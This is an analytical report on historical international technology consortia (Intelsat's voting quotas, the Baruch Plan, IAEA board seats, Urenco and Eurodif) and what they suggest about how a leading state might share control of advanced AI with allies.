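Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of telephone traffic. They counted domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres as well as international ones, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Countries that joined later could receive at most 17% between them, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room.

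| Member | Quota in 1964 (%) | Quota if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Rest of Western Europe | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 3.1 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 2.3 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Forethought gives the American share as 60.1% and says it could never fall below 50.5%. Those figures can't both be right, because new members could reduce the share to 83% of its original size, and 83% of 60.1 is 49.9. The annex to the agreement gives 61.0%, which would fall to 50.6%, so 60.1 is probably a slip that swapped two digits. The difference matters because the Committee that ran Intelsat took ordinary decisions by a majority of the votes cast. The United States would win every such vote with 50.6%, however many countries joined, but the others could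 have combined to outvote it if it had 49.9%.

A higher threshold applied to fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, charges to users, large contracts, launches and the Committee's own rules of procedure. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, which at the start meant a total of at least 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States, and the United States needed at least 12.5 votes from the other members.

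Western Europe had 30.5 votes, enough to block a decision if it stayed united. The Americans had 61 votes and could add at most 8.5 from Canada, Australia and Japan, for a total of 69.5, four short of the 73.5 they needed. The European veto was fragile, because any one of Britain, France and West Germany could break it by changing sides, as could Italy and Switzerland together. The three largest European members could not block a decision by themselves, since their 20.6 votes left 18.4 from other members that the Americans could draw on.

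On some of these matters, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5 after 60 days without a decision. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5.

| Decision | Votes needed at the start | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than half of those cast | The United States |
| The fourteen reserved matters | 73.5 | The United States, or a united Western Europe |
| Some reserved matters after 60 days | 69.5 | The United States, or a united Western Europe with Canada, Australia or Japan |

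Such an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The quorum for a Committee meeting was also the American vote plus 8.5, so Europe couldn't prevent a meeting by staying away. But the Americans still needed all three of their partners, or enough votes from at least one European defector. Britain's 8.4 votes alone would have left them a tenth of a vote short.

The 60-day rule ended the European veto only for decisions on the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches, and only for the first satellite and the basic global network planned for 1967. The veto had no time limit for later improvements. New members could still remove it by joining, because the 12.5-vote threshold was fixed while the founders' quotas shrank. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes and had seats on the Committee, they could side with the four non-European founders to pass a reserved decision over the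 objections of all Western Europe.

The other members could have passed a reserved decision without the United States only if the American share had fallen to 43.75% or less. The guaranteed minimum of 50.6% therefore added little to the American veto and mainly protected American control of ordinary business.

The Committee made most of its decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. The distribution of votes may still have mattered, since members who can predict the result of a vote have good reason to settle beforehand.

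### Control outside the votes

Comsat was both the American member and the manager of the whole system. It drew up the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, chose the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. The Committee had to approve contracts above $500,000, but Comsat wrote the proposals.

The contracts went mostly to American companies. Comsat and the Committee had to buy the best equipment at the best price. They were to spread work among members in proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, and few European firms could match the American bids. The share of spending that went to companies outside the United States was zero for the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3% for the second and 6% for the third, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970).

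Members got access to technical knowledge, but on limited terms. They could use inventions made under Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment, and the clause excluded everything related to rockets and launching. A European firm could therefore learn to make a part for the common satellites, but it got no free right to use that knowledge in a European network and no help launching one.

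This exclusion mattered because the United States kept rivals out through its monopoly on Western launches, which the charter did not cover. The preamble sets the aim of a single global system, but none of the fifteen articles forbids a member to build another. The United States imposed that restriction, the tightest in the arrangement, through a White House directive of September 1965 that told agencies not to help other countries develop communications satellites outside Intelsat. The directive was enough to block rival systems because no other Western country had a suitable rocket.

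A member could leave on three months' notice, but it still had to pay its dues and an agreed sum towards contracts already signed. The exit clause did not provide for a refund of what the member had invested.

### A promise to renegotiate

American officials wrote in their position paper for the first major meeting with the Europeans, at Rome in February 1964, that US bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". They expected the Europeans to accept Comsat as manager for the time being, and to ask in return for assurances about the permanent organisation. The final bargain was close to this. American negotiators sought the longest interim period they could get, and promised a new agreement at the end of it.

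The decisions the United States cared about most would also be made in the early years, above all the choice between medium-orbit and geostationary satellites. It got the geostationary system. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Influence after that mattered less to the United States, which made it easier to promise to give up.

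Under the interim agreement, the Committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, the United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members were to aim for a new agreement by January 1970. The new agreement had to protect existing investments, stay open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications), and give every party a chance to help determine general policy. But the interim agreement had no expiry date and would stay in force until a new one replaced it, so any delay prolonged American control.

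The delay lasted three years. The conference opened in February 1969, and participants settled the text in May 1971 after two more full sessions and a series of drafting meetings. *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) opened for signature that August, seven years to the day after the interim agreement, and took effect in February 1973. Abbott Washburn, who worked on the talks for the American side, told COMSAT History that the central question was whether and how to internationalise a body that had been "very much a creature of the United States". Japan and Australia, two of the countries the United States had brought in to balance Europe, proposed the compromise that broke the deadlock.

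The United States made large concessions in the new agreement. Its vote was capped at 40%, however much it used the system. It could no longer decide ordinary business alone, and it lost its veto. A new Assembly gave each member government one vote. Intelsat's own staff would replace Comsat as manager, but the handover lasted until 1979, so Comsat managed the system for fifteen years under an arrangement meant to last about five. Members could also set up regional systems if these were technically compatible with Intelsat and did it no significant economic harm.

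When the United States kept its promise to share power in Intelsat, its partners had grown stronger, as everyone had expected, and it already had the satellites it wanted. The case is much weaker evidence that a leading state will keep such a promise when its partners have become weaker since it made the promise, which is when the commitment problem is serious.

### Symphonie and the launch monopoly

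In June 1967 France and West Germany, both founding members of Intelsat, merged their national satellite projects into one called Symphonie. Its two satellites would serve Europe, Africa, the Middle East and parts of the Americas. CIA analysts judged that France and Germany wanted a larger share of Intelsat's contracts and a stronger position against the United States.

Symphonie was in trouble as an engineering project. Its estimated cost rose from $40 million to almost $130 million in three years, and its launch date slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. One cause was a rule that French and German companies receive equal shares of the work, which forced managers to keep reassigning it. Each satellite would carry two television channels, while the Intelsat IV satellites, due to launch earlier, would carry twelve.

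Symphonie was more successful as leverage, even before its launch. Non-American companies won between 28% and 37% of the work on Intelsat IV, up from 6% on the previous generation. The CIA memorandum cites this as evidence that the investment in European technology had brought some benefit, though Intelsat's other members had also been pressing Comsat to spread the work. By December 1970, the members had accepted regional systems in principle, under pressure from Symphonie's backers, other Western European countries and Japan.

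Symphonie still needed a rocket. The European one, Europa, had not yet put anything into orbit, so Symphonie's sponsors asked the American space agency, NASA, to launch the satellites. In October 1968 NASA offered to do so for a fee if both sides could agree that the satellites were experimental. A French foreign ministry official liked the reply but regretted that the American definition of an experiment seemed to rule out regular government traffic.

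American officials knew how valuable the launch monopoly was. A week after NASA's reply reached Paris, the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management wrote in a memorandum, *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), that launch services were the one area where the United States could protect its commitments to Intelsat. The office advised against promising anyone a launch before the 1969 conference without protection for Intelsat. This advice extended to Canada, which wanted a purely domestic satellite, because France would immediately ask for the same.

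The terms shifted again when Washington invited Europe to help pay for its post-Apollo space programme. In October 1970 it offered to launch European satellites in return for a substantial contribution, unless Intelsat made a finding against them. The Europeans understood that such a finding would require a two-thirds vote. Comsat objected in December. The following month Under Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, assured the company's president that the United States would instead interpret the draft agreement as requiring a two-thirds vote in favour of a regional system.

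Intelsat had 77 members about this time, so two-thirds meant 52 votes if all of them took part. Under the first reading, 26 friendly governments could have protected a European system, while under the second, 26 unfriendly ones could stop it. The United States would have one vote in the Assembly, like every other member, but Johnson added that there was "only the remotest possibility" of a two-thirds majority for a proposal that Washington opposed as harmful to Intelsat.

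### Ariane

The same letter shows that Washington would have preferred Europe to give up its own rocket and spend the money on the American programme. Later in 1971 the United States stopped tying launches to a European contribution, which the historian Lorenza Sebesta calls "decoupling" in *US-European space cooperation in the post-Apollo programme*. Washington still required Intelsat's approval, and President Nixon confirmed the policy in October 1972. By then Europa had failed again, and the European governments cancelled it in April 1973. In July they agreed to build a new rocket, Ariane.

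After Symphonie lost its European launcher, its sponsors turned back to NASA. The three governments settled the terms in June 1974, in notes published in the Treaties and Other International Acts Series as *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites* (1974). NASA launched the satellites from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, NASA's contract allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but no commercial ones, which ended any hope of competing with Intelsat.

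European governments chose to build Ariane eleven months before they accepted the final launch terms, so the contract itself can't have caused that choice. The decision followed nearly five years of conditional and changing American offers. The popular story is still that this ban produced Ariane, and Hubert Curien, who headed the French and European space agencies, came close to saying so. In Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, he credited Symphonie with helping to bring about the decision to build the rocket, so that Europe would not have to rely on others to launch its satellites.

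Those offers were one of several reasons Europe built Ariane. Europe had been trying to build a launcher since the early 1960s, and France wanted one whatever Washington did. West Germany and Britain had doubts, but agreed to Ariane as part of a package that included projects they cared about more: a laboratory to fly on the Space Shuttle and a maritime satellite. American policy probably mattered most because it gave the French an argument their partners found hard to answer. A firm American promise to launch any European satellite would have removed that argument and might have stopped the project.

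Ariane was a success. Intelsat placed an order in 1977, two years before the rocket first flew. The man who proposed Arianespace, the company that sold the launches, recalled in Via Satellite (2026) that the order made his plan more credible. In 1986, after an Ariane accident destroyed an Intelsat satellite, the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Satellite-Orbiter Falters and Is Destroyed* described the rocket as the top competitor to the Space Shuttle.

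The United States was thus able to use its launch monopoly for about fourteen years, from the 1965 directive to Ariane's first flight. In that time it kept Symphonie out of the market and slowed the growth of regional networks. But using the monopoly this way also created a competitor in rockets, an industry that Intelsat's charter did not cover.

### Competition and privatisation

The Soviet Union set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat's serious competitors came from its own members. Canada and the United States launched domestic satellites in the early 1970s, and a European regional network followed in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat internationally. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988 and began to take telephone traffic from Intelsat.

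Intelsat's rules made it hard to respond to competition. It could not charge different prices on different routes, so when competitors forced prices down between rich countries, it had to lower them for poor countries too. This helped poor countries but gave rich ones less reason to support the organisation. The end of the Cold War also removed the original American motive for backing it. The members moved five satellites into a separate company in 1998 and privatised the rest in 2001.

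### How far the case carries over to AI

Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that a multilateral project to build a commercially and strategically important technology can work. It lists four ways in which AGI would differ and concludes that none of them makes the model useless, though some look more damaging than it suggests.

The first difference favours the allies. For satellites, the United States needed radio frequencies and ground stations from other countries but no technology. For AI, it needs advanced chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and nobody can currently replace either company. Allies should therefore be able to get better terms than Europe did in 1964. The talks might also take longer, since one reason the Europeans settled within two years was that they had so little leverage. The allies' leverage could shrink if the United States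 built its own chip industry or had already bought enough chips to develop AGI. Only a few places have this leverage, and a government with no chip industry gains from ASML's position only if the Dutch negotiate alongside it, as the Europeans did with one another in 1964.

Another difference, which Forethought does not list, weakens the allies' bargaining position. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, so a foreign government could keep its country out of the network by refusing to build one. But an AI company can serve customers over the internet even in a country whose government has not signed an agreement.

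Military value is the hardest problem, and it nearly caused trouble even for satellites. In early 1964 the Defense Department and Comsat discussed a shared system, which the Europeans understood to mean that half the capacity would be reserved for the American military. European officials called the idea a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said that they could not join on those terms. The armed forces eventually launched their own satellites, so Intelsat could remain a civilian business, although American arms-export rules still kept some technical information from it. A general-purpose AI model could not be divided as neatly into separate military and civilian systems.

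One of Forethought's answers is to limit membership, perhaps to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But Taiwan and the Netherlands are not members, and the partners the United States would find easiest to trust with military technology are mostly not the ones whose chips and chipmaking machines it needs.

The benefits of AI would also be much larger than those of satellites. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and argues that even a small share of such a large market should tempt allies to join on poor terms. That is reasonable if governments care mainly about how much they gain. But if they care about gaining more than others, as they usually do with weapons, larger benefits give them more reason to fight over the shares.

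The role of government also differs. The US government had developed much of the satellite technology and owned every rocket that could launch it. Congress was able to create Comsat before AT&T or anyone else had a commercial network in orbit. An AI version of Comsat would have to start from private companies that already own the leading models and most of the chips.

Whether the United States expects its lead to grow or shrink may matter more than any of these. In 1964 it gave up later influence that it expected to lose anyway. Forethought accepts that the United States would be less willing to make such a trade if it expected its dominance in AI to grow. Its allies would then also have less reason to accept an interim agreement on American terms.

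## Historical cases: nuclear weapons and uranium enrichment

Nuclear technology is a harder test of a leading state's willingness to share than Intelsat, which mainly carried telephone calls, because a partner may later become an enemy or pass the knowledge to one. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it dominated the supply of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc until the 1970s. Over those years it shared nuclear technology with some countries, refused others, and reversed its policy toward several.

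### Britain's loss and recovery of access

Britain was the first country to start a serious bomb project, but it could not spare the resources to finish it in wartime. Instead, it joined the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner and sent its scientists there, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern nuclear weapons.

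In the secret Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would pool their resources, and that neither would use the bomb against a third country, or tell a third country about it, without the other's consent. These promises were mutual, but a one-sided clause gave the United States a veto over Britain's commercial and industrial use of nuclear energy after the war.

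Secrecy made the agreement fragile. Zaidi and Dafoe note that most American policymakers, including Truman, did not know of Roosevelt's wartime promise to cooperate with Churchill, and that Truman ignored it when he found out. In August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, also known as the McMahon Act, which created a civilian commission to run the American programme and barred sharing weapons information with any other country, including Britain.

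By then Britain had already made its contribution and could not withdraw it, but its scientists came home with what they had learned. One of them, William Penney, led the work on a British bomb. The United States refused to help Britain build an enrichment plant (Krass, 1983, *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*). Britain still tested its first bomb in October 1952 and brought its own enrichment plant into operation between 1954 and 1957.

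The dates only partly support the common view that Britain regained access by showing that it could manage without it. Britain's 1952 atomic test did not restore cooperation on weapons, and a month later the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen device. Britain decided in 1954 to build its own hydrogen bomb and carried out nine tests in the Pacific in 1957 and 1958. The first fully successful one was on 8 November 1957, two weeks after President Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law. The Soviet Union had just launched the first satellite when Eisenhower made that promise, and the United States wanted its allies' scientists to work with its own.

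Britain's weapons programme did, however, make it eligible for American help. The amended US law of July 1958 allowed the government to share sensitive weapons information only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on atomic weapons, and Britain was the only one that had. The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that month, and it still lets them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

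France tested a bomb in 1960 and opened an enrichment plant a few years later, against strong American opposition. Krass reports that from 1958 onwards the United States also hinted that France might be able to buy American uranium for its weapons, so the French programme attracted offers as well as opposition. But France got no agreement as broad as Britain's. A country therefore seems to have needed its own programme to get access to American weapons designs, but that was not enough. The United States also had to trust the country and want its help.

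Sharing had also become less risky for the United States. The Soviet Union had already built both kinds of bomb, so withholding the designs from Britain did much less to keep them from Moscow.

The new access also made Britain dependent on the United States. Britain planned to arm its bombers with an American missile, Skybolt, but the United States cancelled it in 1962 because its own forces no longer needed it. Macmillan had to ask for a replacement at an emergency meeting, where he obtained the right to buy Polaris submarine missiles.

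The wartime restrictions still had force after the wartime cooperation ended. When France asked for British help with an enrichment plant in 1954, the United States objected on the basis of the Quebec Agreement's terms, even though the agreement had expired in 1948. Britain withdrew early in 1955.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up all its nuclear bombs if certain conditions were met. It had about seven that January, although one American war plan from that month assumed 196.

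A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the first detailed scheme. The committee did not believe inspectors could catch a government that ran its own nuclear plants, so it proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own all the uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory. In bargaining theory terms, this was meant to protect each member's outside option.

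President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch changed it before introducing it at the United Nations on 14 June 1946 (Williams 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a rival proposal.

| Question | Acheson and Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants? | The UN authority | The UN authority | National governments |
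| Who mines and refines uranium? | The UN authority | Private industry, under the authority's supervision | National governments |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | In the last stage | In the last stage | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| How are violators dealt with? | Openness gives the others warning | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each state punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto remains |

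The order of steps did the most to favour the United States. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States kept its bombs and could make more. If the process broke down halfway, the United States would still have its weapons and a good idea of which Soviet sites to target. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could stop at any stage having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both immediately.

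Gromyko's plan, by contrast, would have disarmed the United States within months and left it to trust that nobody else was building a bomb. Spreading the plants among countries would have made a late collapse of the agreement less dangerous, but it would not have reduced the danger in the years before those plants existed. This is a severe case of the commitment problem, because whichever side moved first would be weaker if the other then failed to follow through.

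Baruch nevertheless spent much of his effort trying to remove the Security Council veto for atomic violations, since it would have let the Soviet Union block its own punishment. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the point unimportant. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty and started making bombs, a veto would not stop other states from responding however they chose, including by war. The Soviet side had a broader worry about votes. One of its scientific advisers predicted that any international authority would in practice be American, since the United States and its friends dominated the United Nations.

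In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was generally understood as a refusal. The American and Soviet nuclear programmes had both continued throughout the talks, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether the plan ever had a chance. Zaidi and Dafoe think it failed for several reasons, each of which might have been enough, and that better drafting would have made no difference. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials preferred to keep their weapons. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb.

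Others give more weight to individuals. Among the historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Gregg Herken attributes Baruch's changes partly to vanity, while Shane Maddock's work supports the view that Baruch meant the plan as propaganda. Katherine Sibley argues that the discovery of Soviet espionage damaged American trust, but Herken doubts that it mattered much. Krass thinks the plan had most of the features an effective treaty would need but showed little understanding of politics.

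The structural explanation is more convincing, though historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Gromyko's statement that Stalin would never have given up his bomb dates from forty years later.

The United States overestimated how long its nuclear lead would last, which probably also made it less willing to make concessions for an agreement. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But one later war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and many officials expected to stay ahead in any arms race.

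### The IAEA's reserved seats

The next American offer was much smaller. In 1953 Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was established in July 1957. By then the United States had lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons, but it still had by far the most civil nuclear technology to offer.

A few states wrote most of the charter. The United States negotiated a draft with seven others, then showed it to the Soviet Union. Twelve governments revised it in Washington in early 1956. When 86 states met that autumn to adopt it, the drafters and their allies resisted changes to what they called a delicate balance. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history based on the agency's archives, traces the argument over who would sit on the Board of Governors.

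The first Board had 23 members, which states could join in three ways:

- Ten seats went to the states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a description that included the production of raw materials. Five were the most advanced overall: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The other five were the most advanced in regions that those states did not represent: Brazil, India, Japan, Australia and South Africa.
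- Three seats went to other producers of raw materials and a supplier of technical assistance.
- The General Conference, in which every member state takes part, elected the remaining ten.

The outgoing Board designated the members in the first two groups each year, so 13 of the 23 seats were filled without a general vote. India's delegate warned of a colonial situation in the atomic age. Egypt wanted states to prove their claims to be advanced. But Belgium, which controlled important uranium supplies, argued that producers had a right to seats because there would be no agency without producers.

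One advantage of choosing countries by technical rank rather than by name is that others can qualify by catching up. But at the Board, countries that already had seats judged who was advanced. The United States drew its influence from the many friendly countries on the Board, as the formula gave it no veto or extra votes. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained of an automatic Western majority.

States without reserved seats gained representation on the Board slowly. In 1961 the General Conference agreed to add two elected seats to improve the representation of Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but at the same meeting it failed to elect an African candidate. The Board let Ghana and Tunisia attend without a vote until the change took effect in 1963. Another expansion followed in 1973. Members approved a further one in 1999, but as of 2026 too few had ratified it to bring it into force.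 By contrast, a 1984 amendment that made room for China among the designated members was in force by 1990. Adding one powerful state was clearly easier than redistributing seats among many weak ones, although the comparison is not quite fair because Mayhew shows that disputes between regions also complicated the 1999 expansion.

Countries got help with research, reactors and materials in return for accepting inspections, called safeguards. The IAEA's statute requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not further any military purpose. The United States made similar bargains directly with individual countries.

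Neither arrangement included the technology to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and some bombs need. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for a typical power reactor and to around 90% for a weapon, and the same kind of plant can do both. Krass explains that the United States kept the process secret because it feared that an enrichment plant would give a country access to bomb material. It also wanted other countries to keep depending on American fuel so that it could enforce its conditions.

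The Soviet Union learned the risk of omitting this precaution after it helped China build an enrichment plant. It ended its assistance in 1959, but China finished the plant by itself and used the plant's uranium in a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union had not exported enrichment technology again by 1983, when Krass published his study.

### Urenco: equal partners

Western European governments did not want to rely on American fuel indefinitely, and in the mid-1950s France pressed its neighbours to build a joint enrichment plant. The United States, which had more enrichment capacity than its weapons programme needed, responded by offering plentiful enriched uranium at a low price. The offer met Europe's immediate need for fuel, but it also reduced support for the joint plant, which would have given Europe an alternative to American supply.

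The American, British and French plants used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers and is economical only in large, expensive plants. A newer method, the gas centrifuge, separates the isotopes by spinning the gas at very high speed and works on a smaller scale. In 1960 the United States asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep their centrifuge research secret, but it could not stop them from continuing, and each developed centrifuges during the 1960s.

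The three countries signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 and set up Urenco to run the plants. The treaty, printed in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gave the countries equal standing. Each could take an equal share in the joint companies. A Joint Committee, in which each government had one vote, had to agree unanimously on exports, technology transfers, security and the location of plants.

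The treaty restricted competition without ruling it out. A member that wanted to start new commercial research on centrifuges had to offer the programme to the joint companies first. If they did not accept within four months, the member could go ahead alone, but it had to offer the companies the results before using them. The joint companies had to fill any order from a customer in a member country, provided that country covered any part of the extra cost that the other members would not. After ten years, any member could leave on one year's notice.

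Equality was easier to agree on because no member was far ahead in centrifuges. Britain had earlier led Germany in gaseous diffusion, another way of enriching uranium, and had refused to share the technique. It offered only a commercial stake in an enlarged British plant, and Germany declined the offer. This is only one pair of cases, but it fits the prediction that a leader offers money or output more readily than knowledge.

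Urenco took a long time to become a real alternative to American supply. In 1978, eight years after the treaty, a new American law tightened the conditions on nuclear exports. When the European Community refused to renegotiate its existing agreements, the United States temporarily stopped supplying it with enriched uranium. European plants could not yet fill the gap, and several power stations were at risk of shutting down until a compromise restored supplies.

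Krass judged consortia by how well they prevented the spread of weapons. He disliked Urenco's design because each partner could end up with its own enrichment plant if they separated, and he would have preferred a single plant. Urenco's design benefited the partners, however, because none of them could be shut out. In any consortium that handles a dangerous technology, preventing its spread conflicts with ensuring that no partner can be shut out.

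Pakistan secretly obtained information from Urenco's Dutch plants and used it to build its own enrichment plants. The unanimity rule gave the Netherlands the power to stop West Germany from selling centrifuge technology to Brazil. But the rule covered only centrifuges, so West Germany sold Brazil a less developed enrichment method instead.

### Eurodif: shares without technology

In 1973 France organised a rival company, Eurodif, to build a large gaseous diffusion plant at Tricastin in southern France. France needed partners to supply capital and promise to buy the output. Belgium, Italy and Spain joined. Sweden withdrew in 1974, and Iran took over Sweden's 10% stake the following year.

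Iran entered the talks with strong bargaining power. Oil prices had risen sharply, and *Oil for Atoms* (2022) describes how the shah offered France petroleum in exchange for reactors just as the French economy was in serious trouble. In 1974 Iran lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion for the Eurodif plant. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the uranium the plant enriched, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million towards future supplies.

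After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government cancelled the contract and stopped paying. It spent more than ten years trying to get the money back, while French companies claimed compensation for their cancelled orders. Late in the negotiations, Iran also asked for enriched uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* reported in July 1991 that this request had stalled the talks. France said the old contract had expired in 1990. The settlement at the end of 1991 returned $1.6 billion to Iran, including interest, but gave it no fuel.

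Iran still indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif, through its 40% share of a French-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that under the 1991 agreements the stake gave Iran "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium". By then Iran could not collect its dividends either, because UN sanctions had frozen them.

Iranian officials have cited Eurodif as proof that their country can't rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself. The episode is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Iran was the first to cancel. But when Iran later wanted the uranium after all, its shares gave it no way to change France's mind. Krass found that France had not passed the sensitive parts of the technology to any of the other partners either, though they could buy fuel.

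| | Urenco | Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Three equal shares | France held the largest share, and four partners held the rest |
| Who had the technology | All three members | France |
| Location of plants | Britain and the Netherlands, later Germany too | France |
| Control of sensitive decisions | A committee of three governments, each with a veto | The French atomic energy commission, under French law |
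| What a member could fall back on | Its own expertise and, in time, its own plant | A claim to its money |

A 10% share in Urenco would have been worth more to Iran than 10% of Eurodif only if it had come with a seat on the Joint Committee and access to the centrifuges. Ownership and control are separate even at Urenco. Two energy companies, E.ON and RWE, hold the German third of the shares, while the governments supervise the technology through the treaty, as Urenco's *Governance* explains. When a sale of some of the shares seemed likely, Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) judged in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* that it would probably not increase the risk of weapons spreading.

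The members' investment in technology later gave them bargaining power. In 1992 the United States signed a treaty with the three governments so that Urenco could build a plant on American soil, and in 2005 France signed another to complete its purchase of a share in Urenco's centrifuge business. Both countries had once been ahead of Urenco's members in enrichment, but they accepted the Almelo conditions to get the newer centrifuge technology.

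### How far the nuclear evidence applies to AI

Governments owned nearly all nuclear technology in the 1940s, so a leading state could deliver what it promised in an agreement. Companies own the leading AI models, so the nuclear record is a poor guide to how easily a state could pool AI technology with others. It is a better guide to how a state might withdraw access, because a government can restrict exports of something it doesn't own. The McMahon Act and the 1978 law also show that a legislature can undo what a president or an earlier government has agreed to.

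Nuclear materials are comparatively easy to find and count. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, large plants and usually a test. Inspectors could also look for the large buildings full of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model, but the finished weights are a file that someone can copy. Pakistan needed years of engineering to turn stolen designs into enriched uranium, whereas a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once. Any "IAEA for AI" would therefore have to account for how easily models can be copied and used.

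The Acheson-Lilienthal report also shows the risk of relying on technical fixes. It assumed that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs, but other scientists soon said this would not work reliably. Forethought's suggestion of splitting encrypted model weights among several founders similarly depends on a technical safeguard working, as Forethought openly acknowledges.

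In 1946 nuclear energy had no commercial market, so no company stood to lose its customers to a UN authority. AI already earns large sums. The enrichment industry of the 1970s is therefore a closer comparison than the Baruch Plan, especially for states that might pay for a data centre abroad. If they get only the right to send queries to a model there, their position is much like that of Eurodif's minority partners. The comparison is weaker for a member that receives the weights, because reactors use up their fuel and the supplier can stop the next delivery, while a model keeps working until a better one makes it obsolete.

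Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which may be the most important for bargaining. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, additional ones add little to its security. This limited what the United States stood to lose by sharing designs with Britain in 1958. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, so a leading state may remain reluctant to share even after others have nearly caught up.

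## Comparisons: CERN, the space station, the F-35 and voting reform elsewhere

If a leading state keeps more for itself when it fears helping a future enemy, its terms should be stricter for more military technology. Three more consortia allow a rough check of this. CERN does particle physics and has no dominant member. The United States leads both the International Space Station, a civilian laboratory, and the F-35 programme, which builds a stealth fighter.

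| Term | CERN | Space station | F-35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per member state | Consensus, or the American chair decides | Consensus on some shared decisions |
| Funding | By national income | Each partner pays for its own hardware and a share of common costs | Three levels of payment, then the price of the aircraft |
| Who does the work | Firms that win tenders, with some help for members that get too little | Each partner builds its own modules | Firms that offer the best value |
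| Access to results | Everyone, through publication | Fixed shares of laboratory space, power and crew time | The aircraft, without its source code |
| Leaving | Notice runs to the end of the next financial year | One year's notice | Compensation to the other partners, or extra fees on later purchases |
| Dealing with a member at fault | Two-thirds of members can expel it | Partners discuss it and may cut its share | The United States stopped deliveries |

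The terms get stricter from CERN to the space station to the F-35. But these three cases can't show that military value is the reason, because CERN also differs from the other two in having no leader.

### CERN: equal votes among states that were behind

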